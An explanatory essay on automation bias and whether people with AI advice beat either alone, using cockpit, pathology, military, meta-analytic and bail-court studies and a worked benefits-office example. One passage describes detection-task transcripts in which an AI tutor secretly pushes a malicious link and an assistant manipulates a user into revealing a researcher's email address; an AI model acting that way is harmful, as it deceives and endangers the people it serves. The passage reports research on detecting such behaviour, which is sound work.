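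Divided attention can't explain these errors by itself. The students in Skitka's experiment had to track a target with a joystick throughout, which left less attention for the gauges, but those without the aid had the same task and missed almost nothing. If the students with the aid had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they might have tracked the target better than the others, but they didn't. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace. A caseworker with a single claim open can therefore still make these errors.

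Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Feeling less responsible may have made them careless, or students who had stopped checking for some other reason may have said afterwards that they had left the job to the aid.

Skitka then tested whether sharing the work would help by comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in their published account of two-person crews.

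The experiment shows that an office can't assume two people will catch more errors than one just because both are officially responsible. It doesn't show that a second reviewer is useless, because the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A supervisor who countersigns forty decisions while answering email is in much the same position as Skitka's co-pilots.

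When software is nearly always right, checking it seldom turns up an error. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the benefits office, 20 of the 900 unmarked claims are fraudulent, so a caseworker who checked them at random would read about 45 files for each fraud. She could easily give up before finding one. But the rarity of errors can't explain why she would stop red claims without checking them, because 70 of the 100 red claims are honest.

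Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. But an earlier study of pilots found more omission errors among those with more experience.

### When a followed error counts as bias

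Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues would call it automation bias if a pilot followed a faulty navigation instruction while his instruments showed that it was wrong, but not if no instrument contradicted it. By the same reasoning, the caseworker does not show automation bias when she stops an honest red claim whose file contains nothing to suggest that it is honest. She may still have made a different mistake by applying the wrong threshold.

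The evidence also has to be accessible in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. If an office gives a caseworker two minutes for a file that takes ten to read, the fault lies in how the office has organised the work, and a course on automation bias won't give her enough time to read the file.

People's accounts of what they checked are unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing signs that would normally have been present but were not. A caseworker could likewise say sincerely, but wrongly, that she had looked at the payslip. A log of the documents she opened would be better evidence, although it couldn't show whether she had read them carefully.

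Researchers also need to know how often people would have made the same error without the advice, or they may mistake ordinary human error for the software's influence. In the cockpit studies, the paper checklist and the unaided students provided this baseline.

### Thirty-eight overturned judgements

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias among 28 people who work in pathology, most of them doctors with over fifteen years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because a common method of DNA testing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

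Participants made 560 assessments with AI support. In 67 of them, the participant switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

The 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right and so could not have led anyone into this error. To find out how often people gave in to wrong advice, we would need to divide by the number of times they received it. The paper doesn't say how many images the AI put on the wrong side of 25%. Each such image would account for 28 assessments, so the answer could vary widely:

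| Images the AI got wrong | Assessments with wrong advice | Share in which a correct judgement was overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 112 | 34% |
| 7 of 20 | 196 | 19% |
| 10 of 20 | 280 | 14% |

Even these shares would understate how often wrong advice changed people's minds, because some participants were already wrong on their own and had no correct judgement to change.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that the 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other branches of medicine. The match is less reassuring if the other rates were also calculated over all cases, because such rates depend on how often the AI is wrong as well as how readily users believe it. An AI that made half as many mistakes would roughly halve the rate even if its users were just as ready to believe it. Two studies can therefore both report 7% even if one study's users were much readier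 to believe the AI.

The 38 cases may also include some that the AI didn't cause. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same number, and Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates without the AI. Someone who went from 27% to 23% crossed the threshold, perhaps by chance. The count also leaves out much larger changes that the AI did cause if they don't cross the threshold, such as a move from 30% to 80%.

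To measure influence without a threshold, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's estimate is 40% and she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1 and found an average of 0.51.

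A weight near 0.5 isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is usually sensible. The more important question is whether people give good advice more weight than bad advice, and these participants did. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would have arisen even if participants couldn't judge the AI's accuracy, because a person whose first estimate was badly wrong would probably come closer to the truth on a second attempt. But the weight of 0.30 suggests that participants still moved their estimates towards bad advice.

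### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves.

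The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These rates again include trials in which the AI was right. The choice of denominator changes the result considerably:

| Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
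| Those in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right | about 10% | about 35% |

The middle row comes from Kahn and colleagues' statistical model. The bottom row is a rough estimate that assumes half of the advice was wrong and first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. Cadets got 77% right in those rounds and the public 52%. The practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers in the main task were probably less accurate and the true rates somewhat higher.

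The cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice on all of these measures, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but accept that their study can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. With only two possible answers, the other participants' score of 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. A difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

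The cadets did respond to information about the quality of the advice. They switched in 8.5% of trials when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when the researchers described it as still undergoing testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, but both percentages almost certainly include people who rejected nothing.

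The cadets' figure represents 229 of the same 516 trials. The AI should have been right in about half of the 516, or 258. A cadet can reject correct advice only if her first answer was wrong, so for the figure to be correct, cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. They were wrong only 23% of the time. In most of the 229 trials, the cadet had probably given the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. The study is useful evidence about automation bias, but its rates of algorithm aversion are far too high and don't help much in judging which error is more common.

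### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who form their own opinion first have something to compare with the software's score. In Green and Chen's second experiment, people who made a prediction before seeing the score did slightly better than those who saw it straight away. For predictions about defendants, this improvement closed about a quarter of the gap between people shown the score and the software alone, and for loans it closed about half.

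The main risk is that people cling to their first judgement. Staff in several of the seven clinical studies seem to have done this when they rejected correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would generally have been more sensible. Suppose the caseworker puts the chance of fraud at 10%, the software says 50%, and both are equally well informed. Averaging the two gives 30%, which is above the 25% threshold for the home visit. If she moves only 30% of the way, she ends at 22% and doesn't make the visit.

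Judging first also takes time, because she has to assess every claim before the software can save her any work. It is hard to arrange when the software has already selected her cases. If the office sends her only red claims, she knows each one is red as soon as it arrives. To hide the label, the office would have to mix unmarked claims into her queue, which would take more time but might also turn up some of the frauds the software missed.

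A reviewer might cling less to her first judgement if she wrote down the facts that seem important before seeing the label, without deciding on a verdict. None of these experiments tested this, but she would have something to check the label against and less of a position to defend.

### Pauses, prompts and warnings

A cheaper remedy is to interrupt people just before they act. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction that half of the participants received from the aid. It had no effect on either kind of error. She also varied the training:

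| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely too much on such aids, and this is how to avoid it | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a reliable difference. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training, but participants still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors. A person can apply the warning when an instruction appears, but nothing appears to remind her of it when the aid misses an event.

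Jovchevski and colleagues want software to create "epistemic friction", so that people have to think before accepting its output. They propose tools that prompt users to reflect, and *defeaters*, which in philosophy are considerations that undermine a reason for believing something. In the benefits office, a defeater might be a message that the payslip shows a lower income than the one the software used. Skitka's results suggest that such a message would work better than a general instruction to be careful, because the caseworker would not have to find the discrepancy herself. But software can show only the discrepancies it has detected, so this approach is weakest where the software's data are wrong and it has nothing to compare them with.

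In the pathology experiment, participants assessed half of the images with a ten-second countdown. They overturned 19 correct judgements out of 280 with the countdown and the same number without it. But in those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and they gave the AI's advice slightly more weight when they were in a hurry. More time seems to have reduced the size of these errors but not their number, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

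Pausing for a minute on every claim would also take the benefits office almost 17 hours per 1,000 claims. Pausing only on the 100 claims marked red would take less than two hours, but it would not help catch fraud among the unmarked claims.

### Holding people accountable

Telling people that they remain responsible might help if they follow software because they feel it has taken over the job. When Mosier and colleagues tried making their pilots accountable, it had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable, were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and less likely to make errors.

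This finding suggests that an employer won't achieve much just by writing "the caseworker is responsible for the final decision" into a procedure. It doesn't show that feeling accountable reduces errors, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often.

Accountability can also make people more likely to follow the software if managers mainly question decisions that depart from its rating, as with the Home Office's streaming tool. Under a fairer system, managers would review a random sample of all decisions and ask for the same justification whether or not the officer had followed the rating. However, they would then spend much of their time on decisions that turned out to be fine.

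### Planting errors

The cockpit researchers measured automation bias by planting errors, and an office could do the same with its own reviewers. It could mark an old claim red that it knows to be honest, leave the payslip that proves this in the file, and see whether the caseworker stops the payment. It could test for omission errors by using known frauds that carry no label. Giving the same files to other caseworkers with the correct label, or with none, would show how many mistakes people make without the planted errors.

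Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes more frequent. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but they may have noticed more of its mistakes because they were already checking. The finding that people make fewer such errors when the automation's accuracy varies also fits this idea, but neither finding comes from a test of whether planted errors improve decisions on real cases.

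An office would need many planted errors to measure precisely how often a caseworker follows them. If she follows 4 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. If she follows 40 of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. It would therefore make more sense to pool a whole team's results than to discipline one person over a handful of planted errors.

The office would also have to ensure that no planted decision affected a real claimant, and it would be paying staff to process claims that don't exist. If it planted only wrong red labels, caseworkers might learn to doubt every red label. Mixing in old claims with correct labels would let the office see whether caseworkers had become better at telling correct labels from wrong ones or just more suspicious of the software.

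## Whether people with AI advice do better than either alone

A caseworker who follows the software without checking it will make commission errors, but she may still do better than she would alone, as she did when she investigated every red claim. If she is right on 70% of claims and the software is right on 80%, copying it every time raises her accuracy to 80%, even though she meets neither of the two conditions.

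### What copying the software gains

The caseworker could do better still if she and the software make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, 100 claims divide up like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 56 | 14 |
| Caseworker wrong | 24 | 6 |

The reviewer, the software or both are right about 94 of the 100 claims. They disagree about 38, and because each claim is a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right each time. If she always sides with the software, she gets 24 of the 38 right, and her overall accuracy is 80%. If she tosses a coin, she gets about 19 right, and her overall accuracy is about 75%. She has to get at least 25 right to beat the software, and all 38 to reach 94%. Copying the software therefore raises her accuracy from 70% to 80% without any understanding, but she can gain the other 14 points only if she can tell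 which answer is right.

Campagner and colleagues also assume independent errors, but call this an idealised setting. In practice, people and software often find the same cases hard. If the caseworker were wrong about every claim that the software got wrong, they would decide only 80% of claims correctly, even with perfect judgement about when to follow the software.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a user should treat an AI's output as one reason among others and combine it with her own reasons, rather than copy it blindly. In this example, the caseworker would make the same guesses with either approach. Suppose half of the claims are fraudulent, and she and the software are each as accurate on fraudulent claims as on honest ones. If both suspect fraud, the chance of fraud is 56/62, or 90.3%. If only the software suspects it, the chance is 24/38, or 63%, so the software's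 answer is the better guess in both cases.

Her opinion still matters. If stopping a payment requires a chance of fraud above 90%, as in the earlier example, she should stop it only when she and the software both judge it fraudulent. She can know this only if somebody has measured how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

An office could make this a fixed rule and stop a payment only when the software and the caseworker independently suspect fraud. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are fraudulent. The rule would stop about 17 of them and pay about 66 of the 70 honest ones. That makes nearly 83 correct results, compared with the software's 80, without anyone having to judge when the software is wrong. But the rule misses 13 frauds where the software alone would miss 6, and wrongly stops 4 honest claims instead of 14. The office has to decide whether wrongly stopping fewer honest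 claims is worth missing more fraud.

Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. People seem to have more trouble when they see the AI's answer and have to combine it with their own judgement.

### Where copying fails

Copying the software's answers helps a reviewer only if the software is better than she is at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better by copying its answers.

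In the other experiment, consultants who used AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than consultants without it, on tasks the AI could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. To rely on the AI safely, consultants would have needed to know which kind of task they were facing.

Within one caseload, the AI may be more accurate than the person on some cases and less accurate on others. Suppose the benefits office's software is right about 90% of 800 ordinary claims but only 40% of 200 claims from self-employed people, which makes it 80% accurate overall. The caseworker is right 70% of the time on both kinds. Copying the software would improve her overall accuracy, but her accuracy on self-employed claims would fall to 40%. If she knew that the software did badly on those claims, she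 could use her own judgement on them and follow the software on the rest. She would then get 86% of all the claims right.

### Two large reviews of the evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because experiments score performance on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result in their 2024 meta-analysis into *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (average score with AI − average baseline score) ÷ standard deviation.

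The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small experiments' tendency to exaggerate differences. The baseline is people alone when measuring augmentation, and whichever performs better, people alone or the AI alone, when measuring synergy.

A g of 0.64, a "medium" effect, can be large or trivial in practice, depending on how much people's scores vary. Suppose people working alone answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. People with AI would then answer about 76 correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But if the standard deviation were only 3, the gain would be about two questions.

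Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In both reviews, an "effect" is one comparison, and a single experiment can supply several.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
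| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

The two reviews share almost no experiments, yet both found that people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Their estimates of this shortfall, −0.23 and −0.35, have overlapping intervals and come from different tasks, so they don't show that people have become worse at using AI. The shortfall can also grow because the AI has improved. If people with AI improve from 78% to 82% while the AI alone improves from 80% to 90%, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 8, even though both results are better.

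We can't tell much about any particular office from these averages. About 98% of the variation in synergy in the 2024 review, and about 94% in the update, came from something other than chance differences between samples. The type of task explains some of this. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a caseworker does. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 effects and the true effect could be zero.

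Only 54 of the update's 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most could not detect synergy. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the synergy result from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, and had an AI from a different company do the same. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions about titles and abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. That is encouraging, but an error-free sample of 30 could still come from a collection in which one paper in twelve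 contains an error.

### Why it matters who is stronger

The 2024 review found that the result depended heavily on who was better at the task alone: g for synergy was 0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a natural explanation, since a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

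But the same split could appear if people were equally good at judging advice in both situations. Suppose that when a person and an AI disagree, she accepts its answer half of the time when it is right and a fifth of the time when it is wrong. With independent errors, the results would be:

| Person alone | AI alone | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 82.2% |
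| 70% | 80% | 12.0 | 2.8 | 79.2% |

She produces synergy in the first row but not in the second, although she tells good advice from bad equally well in both. When the AI is stronger, she has to accept much more of its advice just to do as well as the AI alone. The negative average for strong AI is therefore weak evidence about how well people understand the advice they receive. The example also matches both reviews' finding that AI helps people more when it is better than they are.

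### Explanations and augmentation

In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, augmentation was greater when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if explanations had no effect). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and that experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

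Even if explanations cause the improvement, they may do so only by making people more likely to copy an AI that outperforms them. The same doubt applied to earlier experiments on explanations.

### Dividing the work

People and an AI can also do different parts of a task, so that nobody has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer to the whole. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion (g for synergy = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and better results on synergy (p = 0.031), although the same warnings apply as for explanations.

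In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to about 420 members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI. Some questions required searching for facts or closely reading a long story. Others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people.

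The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 15.5%. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could therefore have reached only about 78% accuracy. Xu and colleagues chose between the answers according to how confident the model and the people were, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%. Their study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

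They then tried two kinds of help on 122 questions about which the model was relatively unsure. Some participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split the question into smaller ones (about nine on average), passed the ones it was unsure about to the participant, and combined all the answers. This is how often participants were right:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
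|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Saw the model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Shared the smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

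But the evidence that this harmed them is weak. On the questions the model got wrong, participants who saw its answers did no worse than those without help. The 12-point difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval for it runs from −2 to 26 points. Overall, seeing the answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Participants could have got nearly all of that improvement by copying the model's first choice, since the model alone scored 37.7%.

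Sharing the smaller questions avoided the lopsided pattern only because it produced no significant gain in either column. Xu and colleagues think it avoided overreliance because participants didn't see the model's answers. This explanation is doubtful because the screen they describe showed the model's proposed answer to each smaller question.

The method did seem to help when a question consisted of separate factual steps, although these results come from only a handful of questions. It failed on every question about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the case into ten questions about topics like weeds and ground cover, so neither the model nor the participants had to judge whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

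Assigning each whole case to either a person or software could work better than splitting each case between them. In one set of the deception transcripts, people tended to notice when an assistant was manipulating someone into giving away a researcher's email address, while the model tended to detect suspicious links. An organisation could send each kind of case to whichever handles it better. It could not use the model's confidence to sort them, because on the deception tasks that confidence was about the same whether the model was right or wrong.

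The benefits office could use the same approach for its self-employed claimants. If the software handles the 800 ordinary claims and the caseworker handles the other 200, together they reach the same 86% that she could achieve by knowing when to follow the software. She also has five times as long for each claim. Somebody must still find out where the software is weak, but the office can do this once and then assign claims accordingly. However, nobody looks at the 800 ordinary claims, so a broken-leg case among them will go unnoticed. The office would need to keep checking a sample of those claims to find out how many such cases it is missing.

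### What averages can say about the two conditions

The positive results for augmentation make it hard to argue that advice helps only people who understand it, but they don't prove that the participants lacked understanding, because few of the experiments measured what participants knew about the AI's errors. The negative results for synergy are consistent with the claim that reviewers rarely meet the two conditions, but also with well-informed people having nothing to add to a very accurate AI.

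By Berger and colleagues' count, only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers afterwards. Their estimates of synergy were:

| | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

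The direction of the estimates for feedback supports the idea that people combine their judgement with an AI's more successfully once they know its record, but the intervals are wide, so the idea is still only plausible. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and colleagues that some of these experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. A finding of no synergy in such an experiment doesn't show what better-informed reviewers would do.

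The experiments provide even less evidence about whether reviewers weigh what a score leaves out. In the hotel-review experiment, participants read the same reviews that the AI had judged, whereas a caseworker may have spoken to the claimant. Most experiments also gave all mistakes equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare but very harmful errors.

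Suppose the software makes 20 errors in 100 claims, and one of them would make a family homeless. A caseworker who reviews its answers prevents that error but ends up with 22 ordinary ones. A meta-analysis of accuracy counts every error equally, so it would record that the caseworker and software together did worse than the software alone. If making the family homeless is as bad as 50 ordinary errors, the software's errors are equivalent to 69 ordinary ones, compared with 22 when the caseworker reviews its answers.

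A better experiment would randomly assign reviewers to four groups. The first would get only the software's score, the second the score and the software's record of errors, the third the score and extra facts about each case, and the fourth all three. If synergy requires both the record and the extra facts, only the fourth group should beat the software. If the third group also beats it, reviewers can add something useful without knowing the software's record. The experiment would also have to check whether reviewers understood the record, and weight errors by how serious they are.

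### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

It isn't obvious that an office should aim for synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy, which they call complementarity, is evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process. They build on *process reliabilism*, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A patient can therefore have good reason to accept a diagnosis even if neither she nor her doctor could explain how the software reached it.

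On this view, a process can be good without synergy. If an AI never makes a mistake, nobody can improve on it, but a doctor who defers to it is still part of a reliable process. Similarly, if imperfect software is right 99% of the time and the doctor and software together are right 98.9% of the time, there is no synergy, but most patients would be happy with either.

Synergy is not sufficient either. Suppose a doctor picks the right diagnosis from a long list 30% of the time, the software 35% and the two together 40%. They have achieved synergy but are still wrong about most patients. The pair can also do better on average while doing worse than the doctor alone for a particular group. Nobody can observe synergy while making a decision, because measuring it requires the correct answers.

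Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want organisations to check whether the software predicts the right thing or a poor proxy, how accurate the reviewer and software are together for different groups, whether staff know the software's typical errors, and whether somebody monitors results after each update. This shifts much of the responsibility for understanding the software from the reviewer to the organisation. *Epistemic Deference to AI*, by contrast, requires users to keep assessing the AI's reliability as they use it. A caseworker who never learns how most of her cases turned out can hardly do this alone.

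The reliabilist account is weak because it leaves open how much each kind of evidence counts. An office with training certificates and a monitoring committee could call its process reliable without ever measuring how often that process stops honest claims. A claimant has better reason to accept the process if the office can show her that rate, especially for people in her situation.

Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report the resources needed to achieve synergy. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims and raises accuracy from 80% to 81%, she spends about 167 hours to get ten more claims right, or nearly 17 hours for each. That may be worthwhile if each error would mean somebody losing their home, but not if it would cost the council five pounds.

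## Reviewers at work: courts, recruitment and admissions

Judges, recruiters and admissions officers often have a backlog, a manager and a reputation to protect, while most participants in the experiments had none of these. Such pressures can change how reviewers use a score, even if they understand it well.

The best evidence comes from American courts, where judges have used risk scores for years. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted such a score, criticises researchers for often assuming, without evidence, that officials follow software uncritically. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest overreliance.

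### Kentucky's judges drift back

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and may demand money, called bail, as a condition. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when making this decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results using more than a million criminal cases.

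According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, probably because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased, so some judges may have returned to their earlier practices because they saw releases go wrong, and not only out of habit. An evaluation in the first few months would have found a large change in how judges set bail, but most of that change didn't last.

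Virginia's judges also used a sentencing risk score less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on the score, which was introduced in 2003. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but were often lenient with high-scoring young defendants. They may have understood the score and thought that youth was a reason for a shorter sentence. But they also departed from the software's recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for black defendants, which is much harder to defend.

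### Sixty-two bail judges

A judge's overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason:

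| Recommendation | Share of cases | Judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release, with or without conditions | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |

The advice influenced judges' decisions. The share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

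A judge might override the software only because she is more willing to release people. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the same release rate to separate this willingness from skill at predicting. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or get arrested. If the 80 defendants the software rated lowest-risk would have included only 13 such people, she has chosen worse than the software.

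Some of the 80 defendants the software would release are people the judge jailed, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone at or below a given score. Their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves after release. Where no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from the trend across more and less lenient judges.

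They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among people released by 2.4 percentage points.

The successful judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seemed to make better use of facts outside the score. The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff noted in the report. In a survey, the successful judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more on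 demographic factors such as race.

These judges had met much of the first condition. All had been trained on the scoring system and could see every factor it used. Most still overrode its scores badly, so knowing how a score works doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will recognise its mistakes. The judges also tried to meet the second condition by considering facts the score left out, but most gave those facts the wrong weight.

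The study tests for synergy and doesn't show whether judges would have done better or worse without the software. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but a judge who quietly showed mercy for other reasons would look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across defendants of different races, ages and education levels, which makes it less likely that mercy explains the findings. Their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court couldn't simply use these results to let the best six judges override the software and stop everyone else from doing so.

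### How far judges deferred

In this city, most judges would have made more accurate decisions by deferring more. That isn't true of every court, because it depends on how good the software is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. A separate analysis found that the recommendations were wrong more often than judges working alone, and that following them would have meant imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Deferring more to that software might therefore have made judges' decisions worse.

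Judges also deferred selectively. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions of risk stayed the same. The recommendation must therefore have affected them in some way other than improving the prediction.

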